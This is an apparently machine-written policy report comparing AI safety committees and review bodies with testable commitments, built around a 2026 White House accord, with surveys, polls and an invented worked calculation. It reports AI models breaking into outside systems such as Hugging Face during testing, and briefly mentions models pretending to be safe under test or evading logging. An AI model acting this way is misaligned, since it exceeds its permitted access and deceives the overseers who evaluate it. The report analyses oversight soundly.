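# Committees and review bodies as a response to AI risk, compared with testable technical commitments

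## What is being proposed, and what counts as a concrete commitment

Review bodies for artificial intelligence examine the risks of AI systems or the decisions people make about those systems. They include companies' ethics boards, safety committees of company directors, scientific panels and national commissions, and people tend to propose new ones after an AI system has caused alarm. The main alternative is a technical commitment, in which a developer promises to measure something about its models and to act in a stated way if the result is bad. A prominent recent proposal in the United States, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, combines the two. President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Most of it concerns who should examine AI systems, with very little on what would count as a bad result.

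### The White House Accord

As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, "super intelligence" in the accord's title refers broadly to AI and has no technical meaning; Trump prefers the phrase to "artificial intelligence". The six signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos among those who came to the White House that day but did not sign. The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, holds the accord's text.

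The Accord covers companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it has four layers. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the wording. The first layer is internal controls, under which companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want) during training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and says models should "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second layer is a team inside the company that checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed. The third is an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or audits controls. The fourth is an independent board committee, a group of the company's own directors responsible for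 safety, which receives reports from the internal team and the external evaluator and must ensure that problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

None of this has legal force. *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that it sets no consequences for breaches. The wording is also a little unclear about how firm the promise is. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document says companies "should" adopt the four layers. The document's closing lines, however, describe the companies as "committed to doing this" whether or not the law ever requires it.

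According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the Accord has no technical standards for what an auditor must test, no qualifications for auditors or rules on their independence, no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no duty to publish the audits. It also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The commentary called the gaps on auditing understandable in a short voluntary agreement, which seems fair, but also the framework's principal weakness. There were similar gaps in the voluntary safety pledges that seven companies gave Joe Biden's administration in 2023. Some of those pledges called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

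### Who creates a review body, and what it can do

The team, the auditor and the committee in the Accord are all review bodies in the broad sense, meaning standing or temporary groups that examine AI risks or decisions about AI systems, whatever their powers. These bodies vary widely, and the differences that matter most for safety are who creates the body and what it may do about a model.

Companies create some committees and review bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors. Governments create others, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department. A government may also appoint a commission, a temporary public body that investigates a question and recommends policy, as some members of Congress have proposed for AI. A regulator, by contrast, makes and enforces rules. International organisations have their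 own forums. In July 2026, the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers.

The weakest power a review body can have is to advise, which means it can only make recommendations. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior federal officials that Trump announced on 4 October, seems to have only this power over AI companies, since Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the group's work as coordinating federal policy and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities.

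Inspection goes further than advice, because an inspector can see what an adviser has to take on trust. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). External evaluators also inspect, and an embedded evaluator has access like an employee's.

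Some bodies can also cause delays, as OpenAI's committee can by holding back a release while a safety concern remains open. Familiar examples of bodies that can block something outright are easier to find outside AI. Institutional review boards at American hospitals and universities, for instance, can refuse a study on human subjects. A body has the power to stop if it can delay or block the training, internal use or release of a model.

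The Accord does not explicitly give the board committee power to delay a launch, though it would not prevent a company's board from granting that power. It calls only for the committee to oversee, receive reports and ensure that problems get fixed. A committee might interpret "ensure" as permission to delay a launch, or only as a duty to ask engineers about progress on the fixes.

Inspection has its own weakness when the criteria are not published. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for officials to vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. Two months later the White House had no plans to publish the framework behind that vetting, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked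 the president to release it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The inspectors may know what they are testing for, but without the framework nobody else can tell what passing the review means, or whether the standard changed between one model and the next.

### Five parts of a testable commitment

A testable commitment is a promise that specifies a measurement, a threshold, the action that follows, a date or trigger, and someone who can check. For AI, the threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the action is due. A bridge operator, for example, might promise to close the bridge within ten minutes whenever the gauge on the tower shows wind above 60 miles an hour, and to leave the gauge's log open to the highway inspector. Anyone with the log can then check whether the operator kept that promise. A promise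 to "keep the bridge safe in high winds" is too vague to check this way, and after an accident the two sides will argue about what it meant.

When AI companies make promises of this kind, they mostly do so in a safety framework, a published policy that links tests of the company's models to safeguards and decisions. The Accord is a different sort of document, but the same five questions apply to it.

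| Layer of the Accord | Measurement | Threshold | Action | Date or trigger | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Areas to watch, no tests | None | Monitor; nothing specific after a bad result | Throughout training and deployment | Internal team and outside auditor |
| Internal checking team | Whether controls work "as intended" | None | Get issues fixed | Any issue; no deadline | Board committee |
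| External auditor or evaluator | Whether controls work "as intended"; no method | None | Assess; nothing specific after a bad result | No start date or frequency | The auditor, with no stated qualifications |
| Independent board committee | None | None | See that issues get fixed | Any issue; no deadline | Nobody outside the company |

The threshold column is empty, which is the most important gap because without a threshold no particular finding obliges anyone to take a specific action. How strict "fix any issue" is depends on who decides what counts as an issue. The measurement column has a related problem. The internal team and the auditor both ask whether controls operate "as intended" by the company, so a company that set low goals for its controls could pass. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney quoted by MercoPress, made much the same complaint, that the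 Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

The checker column is the fullest and contains the Accord's real content. A company either has or hasn't hired an outside auditor and appointed a board committee, and an outsider can ask for the names of the firm and the directors. But the Accord sets no deadline, so a company that had appointed nobody by the end of the year could say it was still looking.

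### One promise, rewritten

The Accord's most pointed promise is the one about unintended access, and recent events explain why it was included. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during internal testing, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed further incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), which also cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents".

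It is impossible to tell from the Accord's wording how many of those would breach it. "Unintended" could refer to what the developer intended, or the person who gave the model its task, or the owner of the system that the model entered. An attempt that a firewall stopped may or may not count. The promise is to have controls that "ensure" good behaviour, so a company could describe a break-in as the failure of a control it had conscientiously installed, and say it was now fixing the problem, as the Accord requires.

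An outsider could tell whether the company had kept the promise if it were worded as follows. The wording and numbers are illustrative and do not come from any company's policy.

> From 1 March 2027, before any training run, test or internal task in which a model can use a network, the company gives its external evaluator a list of the systems the model may reach. The company logs every connection the model makes. One confirmed connection to an unlisted system whose owner has not agreed to it counts as a breach. Within 24 hours of detecting a breach, the company suspends the run and informs the system's owner. It restarts the run only after the evaluator confirms in writing that the route is closed. Each quarter, the evaluator publishes the number of breaches and the length of each suspension, based on the original logs.

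The measurement is the number of connections off the list, and the threshold is one. The action is to suspend, inform and wait for the evaluator, who does the checking. The whole duty has a start date, and each suspension has a trigger.

Suppose the first quarterly report shows four breaches. The company suspended the run within a day after three of them, but took five days after the other. It has then broken its promise once, not four times, because the rewritten promise covers what the company does after a breach. This is deliberate, since a developer can hardly guarantee that a model will never surprise it, but can guarantee to suspend a run by the next day. Some readers will find this too lenient, and a second promise could limit the number of breaches.

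The rewritten commitment has weaknesses also found in real ones. If the deadline runs from detection, a company benefits from detecting breaches slowly, so the evaluator would need to plant test breaches and measure how long the company took to notice them. A company could submit a list so broad that nothing fell outside it. If a model evaded the logging, the count would stay at zero. If incidents really do run to tens of thousands, a threshold of one might halt a laboratory's work every week, and the company would soon want to loosen or drop the rule. A higher threshold, such as serious damage to someone else's system, would exclude the smaller incidents that serve as warnings.

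Most of the repairs need people to judge whether the list is reasonable, whether an owner truly agreed, and when the rule itself has become foolish and needs changing. The testable version of the promise therefore still needs some kind of review body, but it changes how much of the decision that body has to work out at the time.

### How people received the Accord

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" in remarks carried by Common Dreams. Her main worry is the conflict of interest, since the companies that gain from releasing a model would also judge whether it is fit for release. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned more mildly that self-regulation could mean "only minimal safeguards". Trump answered this kind of criticism by pointing to existing law enforcement. "We automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice,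 the FBI, all of that," he told reporters, according to Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). That covers crimes after the event, but not obviously a company whose only fault was thin safety testing.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw the lack of detail as an advantage. It argued that a voluntary public commitment can change with the technology, and that letting companies choose their own auditors avoids the usual problems of government licensing. The commentary in the National Law Review similarly suggested that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a rule on how to build a model. Cato added that audited procedures leave a record, which would help a court decide after an accident whether the company had been reckless or had faced a hazard nobody knew about.

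Cato also saw a possible means of enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that announces a safety practice and then neglects it may have done that. This would make a voluntary document partly enforceable, but a charge of deception requires a statement definite enough to be false. If a company has promised "robust" controls, the FTC must first establish what "robust" means, and Cato itself asked which agency or document would settle that. Cato also warned that a new laboratory that never signed the Accord would have no obligations under it, and that vague limits on the government's role could leave officials free to punish companies they dislike. The flexibility Cato admires therefore makes the enforcement it hopes for more difficult. The FTC could much more easily enforce a commitment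 like the quarterly count of breaches in the illustration above.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence, so two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. In her example, a firm helps design a company's controls, then audits them within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers might well take for an endorsement of the whole system. Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' own work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from rules that require accredited auditors. However, the Accord does leave independence undefined, and the National Law Review commentary also identified this gap.

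There were few visible steps to carry out the Accord in the weeks after the signing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump had spoken of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", without saying who they would be or what they could do. The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October and has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before the signing, as Eastland noted, so their evaluators cannot simply be credited to the Accord. On 6 November, Desai still described auditors' qualifications and methods as matters for the signatories to settle.

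### The question

The dispute over the Accord is one case of a more general disagreement about how review bodies affect testable commitments. A good enough body might replace them. If experienced people with full access and the power to stop work examine each decision as it comes, perhaps nobody needs to write down thresholds that will be out of date in a year. A body might instead help produce and keep commitments by drafting the thresholds, checking the measurements and making it embarrassing to back out. The signatories' regular meetings on standards could turn into something like this. The gloomier possibility is that the body displaces the commitments, because once a company or government announces a committee, the alarm subsides and so does the pressure that might have produced a definite promise. Critics call the deliberate form of this ethics washing, which means adopting ethical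 language or setting up ethics bodies to gain credit or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Displacement can also happen without cynicism, if everyone sincerely believes that the committee is dealing with the problem.

These possibilities call for different evidence. Evidence that a body can replace testable commitments would be cases in which a body with no fixed rule to apply still stopped or changed a decision that its creator badly wanted to make. Evidence that bodies help would be commitments that a body wrote or policed and that survived after they became difficult to keep. Displacement is the hardest of the three to establish because it concerns promises that nobody made. Usually the best one can do is look at which commitments were under discussion before the body appeared and what happened to them afterwards.

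## The arguments on each side, and how experts rate the options

Choosing between a review body and a testable commitment means choosing between appointing someone to decide and writing down in advance what the decision will be. Economists have long debated this choice for contracts and central banks, and sociologists have studied what committees and formal procedures do inside schools and companies. Their work covers most of the current arguments for and against AI safety bodies.

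### The case for bodies

The most basic argument for a review body is that nobody can write a rule for every hazard. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract cannot cover everything, much depends on who has the right to decide in the cases it leaves out. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that could help people make biological weapons, and its next model instead breaks into other firms' computers during a test. The promise doesn't cover this case, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. Without a review body, that will be the managers who have spent a year building it.

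Only a body with the power to stop can overrule those managers, so the argument from incomplete contracts doesn't support an advisory body. The argument also depends on the members spotting a hazard that the people who wrote the rule missed, though the two groups may well be similar people with similar blind spots. The body does have an advantage in timing, because it looks at a model that exists, whereas the people who wrote the rule had to imagine one.

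Companies also have an incentive to game rules. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers start using it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. For example, a company that must delay any model scoring above 50 on a test of hacking skill might run the test without the software tools a real attacker would use, which would lower the score without making the released model safer. Future models might also only pretend to be safe while under test, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warned in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). Members of a review body can distrust a convenient score and ask for another test.

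But companies can game a review body too, because they learn over time which arguments satisfy its members and usually prepare the documents the members read. An external evaluator with unpublished test questions would prevent much of the gaming of tests without a committee, although someone would have to keep writing new questions.

Some safety decisions involve weighing things that no test measures. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Schuett and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to say what level of risk is acceptable. That is a good argument for using judgement, but a body could weigh the benefits and harms once, publish the result as a threshold and apply it to every later model. If it weighs them afresh each time, it does so after the product is finished and the launch date chosen, when the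 commercial case for release is hardest to resist.

Someone also has to revise the rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on an opinion poll, notes that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even at the slower pace, two years after a threshold is set, models would be able to complete tasks about eleven times as long as when it was set. However, a company that can revise a rule can also weaken it, and will most want to do so when the rule is about to work against its interests. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. One remedy is to require notice and published reasons for any change, and to bar a company from loosening a rule for a model already in training.

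The remaining argument is about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' published policies, argues that independent oversight can keep commercial pressure from overriding safety by separating the people who assess a risk from the people who decide what to do about it. Other high-risk industries do this, but most AI developers have not documented anything equivalent. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25 percent for having a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and both scored 90 percent. The scores rate what the policies promise, so a high score doesn't show that the committee would resist pressure. Separation also has a drawback, because people who aren't involved in the work tend to know less about it.

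### The case against them

Schuett and colleagues point out that a company's directors mostly work part-time and rely on management for information. They suggest that an ethics board could be the directors' independent ally inside the company. But a proper review of how a company manages risk takes a lot of time and specialised knowledge, and they doubt that a part-time ethics board would have enough of either.

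The best reply is to give the body its own sources of information. It could commission outside audits or hire people to look for weaknesses by attacking the model. It could also receive complaints from staff, such as an engineer who has found a severe flaw and whose boss threatens to fire anyone who mentions it. These rights work best when the company writes them down precisely. For example, the company could promise to give the committee the complete test logs five days before every release decision. This is a testable commitment about the body itself, unlike a promise of "appropriate access", which is vague and hard to check.

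Critics also complain that review bodies are slow. Delay may help or harm safety, depending on whether companies can release models while the members deliberate. If a company must wait for approval, delay costs it money but leaves the public no worse protected. A slow body in effect permits a release when the company is free to go ahead unless the body objects. Government commissions are usually closer to this second case, because companies go on training and releasing models while the commission writes its report.

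Consensus can dilute a decision, since a group that must agree on everything tends to settle on what its most reluctant member will accept. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each member of a five-person committee independently has a 0.8 chance of voting to stop a dangerous release. If stopping it requires all five votes, the committee succeeds about 33 percent of the time. With a simple majority it succeeds about 94 percent of the time, and if any one member can stop the release it almost never fails. But if each member also had a 0.1 chance of objecting to a harmless release, letting any one member stop a release would block about 41 percent of the harmless ones. Dilution is therefore a strong objection to unanimity, but a much weaker one to a majority vote with published dissents.

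Capture is harder to fix. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often come to control the agencies that regulate them. A company's review body starts closer to capture than an agency does, because the company chooses the members, pays them and can decline to reappoint them. Defenders of these bodies can fairly answer that companies also influence written thresholds, and often write them. But outsiders can see when a published threshold changes, whereas members can become more accommodating over several years without any single decision that an outsider could identify.

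Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board's work, which would be especially bad if the board can only do quick checks. They think clear expectations and suitable incentives could reduce the problem. That is probably right, but these measures depend on good management, and the company may have set up the board because its management was not handling risk well.

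### Bodies for show

The most sceptical argument is that a review body may benefit its creator even if it has no other effect. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, two American sociologists, proposed in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. The structure brings legitimacy, and with it money and trust, whether or not it improves the work. Organisations then keep the structure separate from people's daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In one of their examples, schools carefully check teachers' certificates and pupils' grade levels but seldom inspect the teaching. Close inspection might show that the teaching does not match the formal structure, so everyone has a reason to avoid it and assume good faith.

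This predicts that a company would announce an AI safety committee prominently, appoint respected people to it, and hold regular meetings, while engineers went on making release decisions on the same schedule as before. No one would need to lie for this to happen, and the members could be sincere and their recommendations excellent.

Critics accuse some companies of "ethics washing", or using ethics work to avoid regulation. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2018 that companies were offering ethics as an alternative to regulation. He proposed conditions for taking such efforts seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight, published reasons for decisions and a stable list of standards. Google's 2019 advisory council, which closed about a week after the company announced it, became a standard example of the problem. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, accepted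 much of this criticism in 2020 but warned against "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss all ethical work because companies misuse some of it. Her warning applies to committees on AI risk, since critics who assume that every new committee is a fraud can't learn from one that works.

Motives are hard to prove, so conduct is more useful evidence. David Hickson and colleagues suggested in 1971 that a unit inside an organisation has power when other units depend on it to handle an uncertainty, it is hard to replace, and it is central to the organisation's work. One way to apply this to a safety body is to ask what would have to change if the company abolished it. The body has some power if releases would then need a new approval route, but probably none if the company would only need to update its website.

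One serious reply to Meyer and Rowan is that structures created for show can gain substance when someone takes them literally. In 2010, Tim Hallett described an American primary school where a new principal distressed teachers by enforcing accountability rules that had been mostly ceremonial. An outsider on an inactive safety committee might do something similar. Another serious reply is that the theory applies equally to written commitments. A company can publish a safety framework full of thresholds to gain legitimacy, then keep it from influencing the people who schedule releases.

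### What can go wrong with promises

A company can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But once houses are built, the government's best choice is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

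Suppose an AI company promises to pause if a model crosses a threshold. The promise builds trust, attracts employees who care about safety, and perhaps makes lawmakers more lenient. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has had most of those benefits. Pausing would cost it revenue and let a competitor catch up, so the managers may reasonably conclude that a pause would now do more harm than good. Lawmakers and employees who foresee this should discount the promise from the start, even if the people making it are honest.

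Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules that are hard to change, but in monetary policy governments mostly relied on a body instead. They gave control of interest rates to central banks run by unelected officials, partly because of Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 argument for appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. Such a body's promises are more believable because its members lack an elected government's reasons to break them. The parallel for AI would be a committee whose members hold no shares in the company, can't be dismissed by its managers, and care more about safety than the average director does. Central banks also have a published inflation target and a monthly inflation figure, and a safety committee without thresholds has no equivalent of either.

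A testable promise covers only what it names, even if the company keeps it. The example promise in the previous section, about Hugging Face-style break-ins, counted network connections, so a model that talked an employee into copying a file onto a memory stick would not breach it. Narrow rules can also draw effort away from whatever they leave out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and an employer rewards only the measurable ones, workers neglect the rest. A teacher paid for test results, for example, may neglect students' curiosity. Similarly, a safety team that must pass five named tests each quarter will have less time to look for dangers the tests don't cover.

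### If-then commitments

In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, proposed if-then commitments, which partly address both problems. Such a commitment says that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay training or release if necessary. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get such help from it.

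The conditional form makes the promise easier to keep. People who disagree about when or whether the capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and they can settle the terms before anyone knows which company those terms will constrain. The promise requires little while the condition is unmet. Most importantly, the developer knows years ahead which safeguards it will need and can start building them. If they are ready when the model crosses the threshold, the developer doesn't need to pause and has little reason to break the promise. A company that hasn't done this work faces the full temptation that Kydland and Prescott described.

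The "if" in an if-then commitment describes a capability rather than a technique, which helps with coverage. A rule against training on certain virology papers would miss a model that learned the same material elsewhere, whereas a rule about a model's ability to guide a novice in making a weapon applies however the model gained that ability and whoever built it.

Neither answer is complete. The commitment doesn't cover capabilities that nobody has listed, and it is much easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a competitor releases a similar model without safeguards, the developer may still decide that its own restraint achieves nothing. People also still have to judge questions such as how much help counts as guiding a novice, whether the safeguards are good enough, and which capability to add to the list next. Clinical trials have long handled this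 by writing stopping rules in advance and having a committee interpret them.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a review body can increase or reduce a rule's value. The calculation covers only releases that are in fact dangerous.

To stop a dangerous release, a body working alone must be informed about the model (probability 0.6), recognise the danger (0.7) and then act (0.5). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.21, so the body misses almost four in five dangerous releases, even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

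A rule working alone also needs three things: it must cover the hazard (0.5), the test must detect the hazard (0.8), and the company must keep the rule (0.5). Multiplying these figures gives 0.20.

With both in place, the rule covers the hazard and the test detects it in 40% of cases (0.5 × 0.8). The company then keeps the rule with probability *k*. In the other 60%, the rule gives no warning, and the body catches its usual 21% of those cases, or about 12.6% of the total. The chance of stopping a dangerous release is therefore 0.40 × *k* + 0.126.

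The result depends on how the body changes *k*. If the company can set the rule aside only when the body grants a waiver in public, with reasons, breaking the rule becomes embarrassing, and *k* might rise to 0.9. If the body can grant waivers quietly, managers gain a respectable way out that they lacked before, and *k* might fall to 0.1.

| Arrangement | Chance that the company keeps the rule | Dangerous releases stopped, per 100 |
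|---|---|---|
| Body alone | No rule | 21 |
| Rule alone | 0.5 | 20 |
| Both, with no effect on keeping the rule | 0.5 | 33 |
| Both, with public waivers | 0.9 | 49 |
| Both, with quiet waivers | 0.1 | 17 |

The quiet waivers leave everyone worse off than either the rule or the body alone would. However, adding a body to the rule does net harm only if *k* drops from 0.5 to below about 0.19. On these figures, effort seems better spent on raising the chance that the company keeps the rule than on making the members braver. Raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.9 stops 16 more dangerous releases per 100, while getting members to act 90% of the time instead of 50% stops only about 10 more.

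This result depends heavily on the assumption that the body gets no second chance to catch a danger that the test detected and the company waived. That makes sense if the body itself granted the waiver, but if another manager did, the body might still step in. If it caught those cases at its usual rate of 0.21, the total with quiet waivers would be about 24 per 100, and the harm would disappear. A body that grants exceptions is therefore more worrying than one that only watches others grant them.

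The calculation leaves out the harm done by stopping safe releases, which is the main complaint of people who dislike both bodies and rules. It also treats all dangers as equally bad. It assumes that the body is as good at catching hazards the rule missed as it is at catching others, which is probably optimistic, since the missed hazards are likely to be unusual. But test results would help inform the body, and the body could add new thresholds to improve the rule's coverage, so the two together might do better than 49. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that forming the body means nobody ever writes the rule. In that case the result is 21, and the loss is the difference between 21 and whatever the two could have achieved together.

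### What experts think

Measuring these probabilities would require a record of many dangerous releases, and none exists. Researchers have instead asked people what companies should do or which measures they think would be effective, but these opinions do not show how well the measures work.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to take a survey in April and May 2023, and 51 responded. In the paper, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. The experts rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

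| What companies should do | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit their models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they find dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Have a board committee for risk | 1.4 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Have outsiders audit their governance | 1.3 |
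| Keep models contained | 1.3 |
| Scale up gradually | 1.2 |

Experts rated tests of models higher than a board committee, but not all technical measures did as well. Containment and gradual scaling scored slightly below the committee, which scored almost exactly the average of 1.39 for all 50 statements. The experts supported almost every statement, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording helped, because people can agree with "third-party audits" without agreeing on who pays or what happens after a bad result. The respondents also suggested 50 practices missing from the list, and an internal review board was one of only two that more than one person mentioned.

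Support fell from 1.9 for testing to 1.6 for pausing after a bad test result. Respondents from the companies gave the pause 1.4 and the others gave it 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few people. It is consistent with a promise becoming less attractive to those who would have to carry it out. The survey has other limits. About half the respondents worked at the companies, the researchers chose whom to invite and probably favoured people they knew, and nobody had to give reasons.

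Risto Uuk and colleagues asked about effectiveness more directly in 2024, when they had 76 experts rate 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction and disruption of critical sectors of the economy. Reporting of safety incidents, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release did best, each with more than 60 percent agreement for all four harms. For disruption of critical sectors, the experts rated governance structures focused on risk above thresholds for intolerable risk and restrictions on capabilities. This suggests that they did not simply prefer technical measures to committees and review bodies. Both surveys found strong support for having outsiders test a specific model before release, which requires both a measurement and someone independent to make it.

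Both surveys are now old for such a fast-moving field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can reconsider in light of the group's answers. The 272 experts considered 24 risks and assigned the most responsibility for dealing with them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments and standards bodies (Noetel, 2026). The researchers did not ask which measures would work or which ones anyone should adopt, and recommended a separate study of that, so their results neither support nor undermine the earlier ratings.

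### What the public thinks

Opinion polls are more recent, and they agree that Americans do not want AI companies to check themselves. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of options. They preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. Support for some form of federal oversight varied with the wording of the question, but it was a majority in all eight versions, ranging from 59 to 78 percent.

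Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day after the White House Accord was signed, found that 86 percent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 24 percent had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Accord did not obviously change public opinion. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed likely voters between 7 and 15 October, one to two weeks after the signing, and found that nearly seven in ten thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. The poll covered only Georgia, but 61 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats held this view.

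Polls provide much less evidence on whether people prefer a body or a definite rule, since hardly any include that question. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closest. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. It found that 89 percent supported making companies publish the results of safety tests, and 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Slightly fewer, 80 percent, supported giving the federal government power to block a risky system. Respondents could support all of these, and most did, so the poll doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose. They were also wary of industry-drafted regulations, which 43 percent thought were mainly for the companies' benefit and 9 percent thought were mainly to protect the public.

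A popular measure may also be vague. The most popular idea in the AI Policy Institute poll was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, with 86 percent support. The question did not specify how the switch would work, who would control it or when they would have to use it.

The public agrees less about who should do the checking. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) quotes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72 percent wanted independent experts to run safety tests. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. But MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it. Much of the difference is probably due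 to the options each poll offered, because someone who distrusts companies will accept either independent experts or a government agency if that is the only alternative in the question.

A survey that offered a wider choice of institutions found less certainty. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) analysed answers that 2,000 American adults gave in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at six or higher. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an institution picked either a partnership between government and business or a partnership of several countries. Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as having no opinion, though it could equally mean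 that respondents trusted nobody on the list. The question was also about running the systems, and someone might trust a company to operate a model but want an outsider to inspect it.

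## Technical commitments: what companies wrote and what they kept

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris the following February. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. It was easy to check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. Twelve companies, including some that signed later, eventually published one. Six other signatories, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, still had not when the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the field in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

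### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI's researchers derived 65 criteria from established practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company could score from 0 percent, if its framework did not address the criterion, to 100 percent on each one. Commitments worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

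| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
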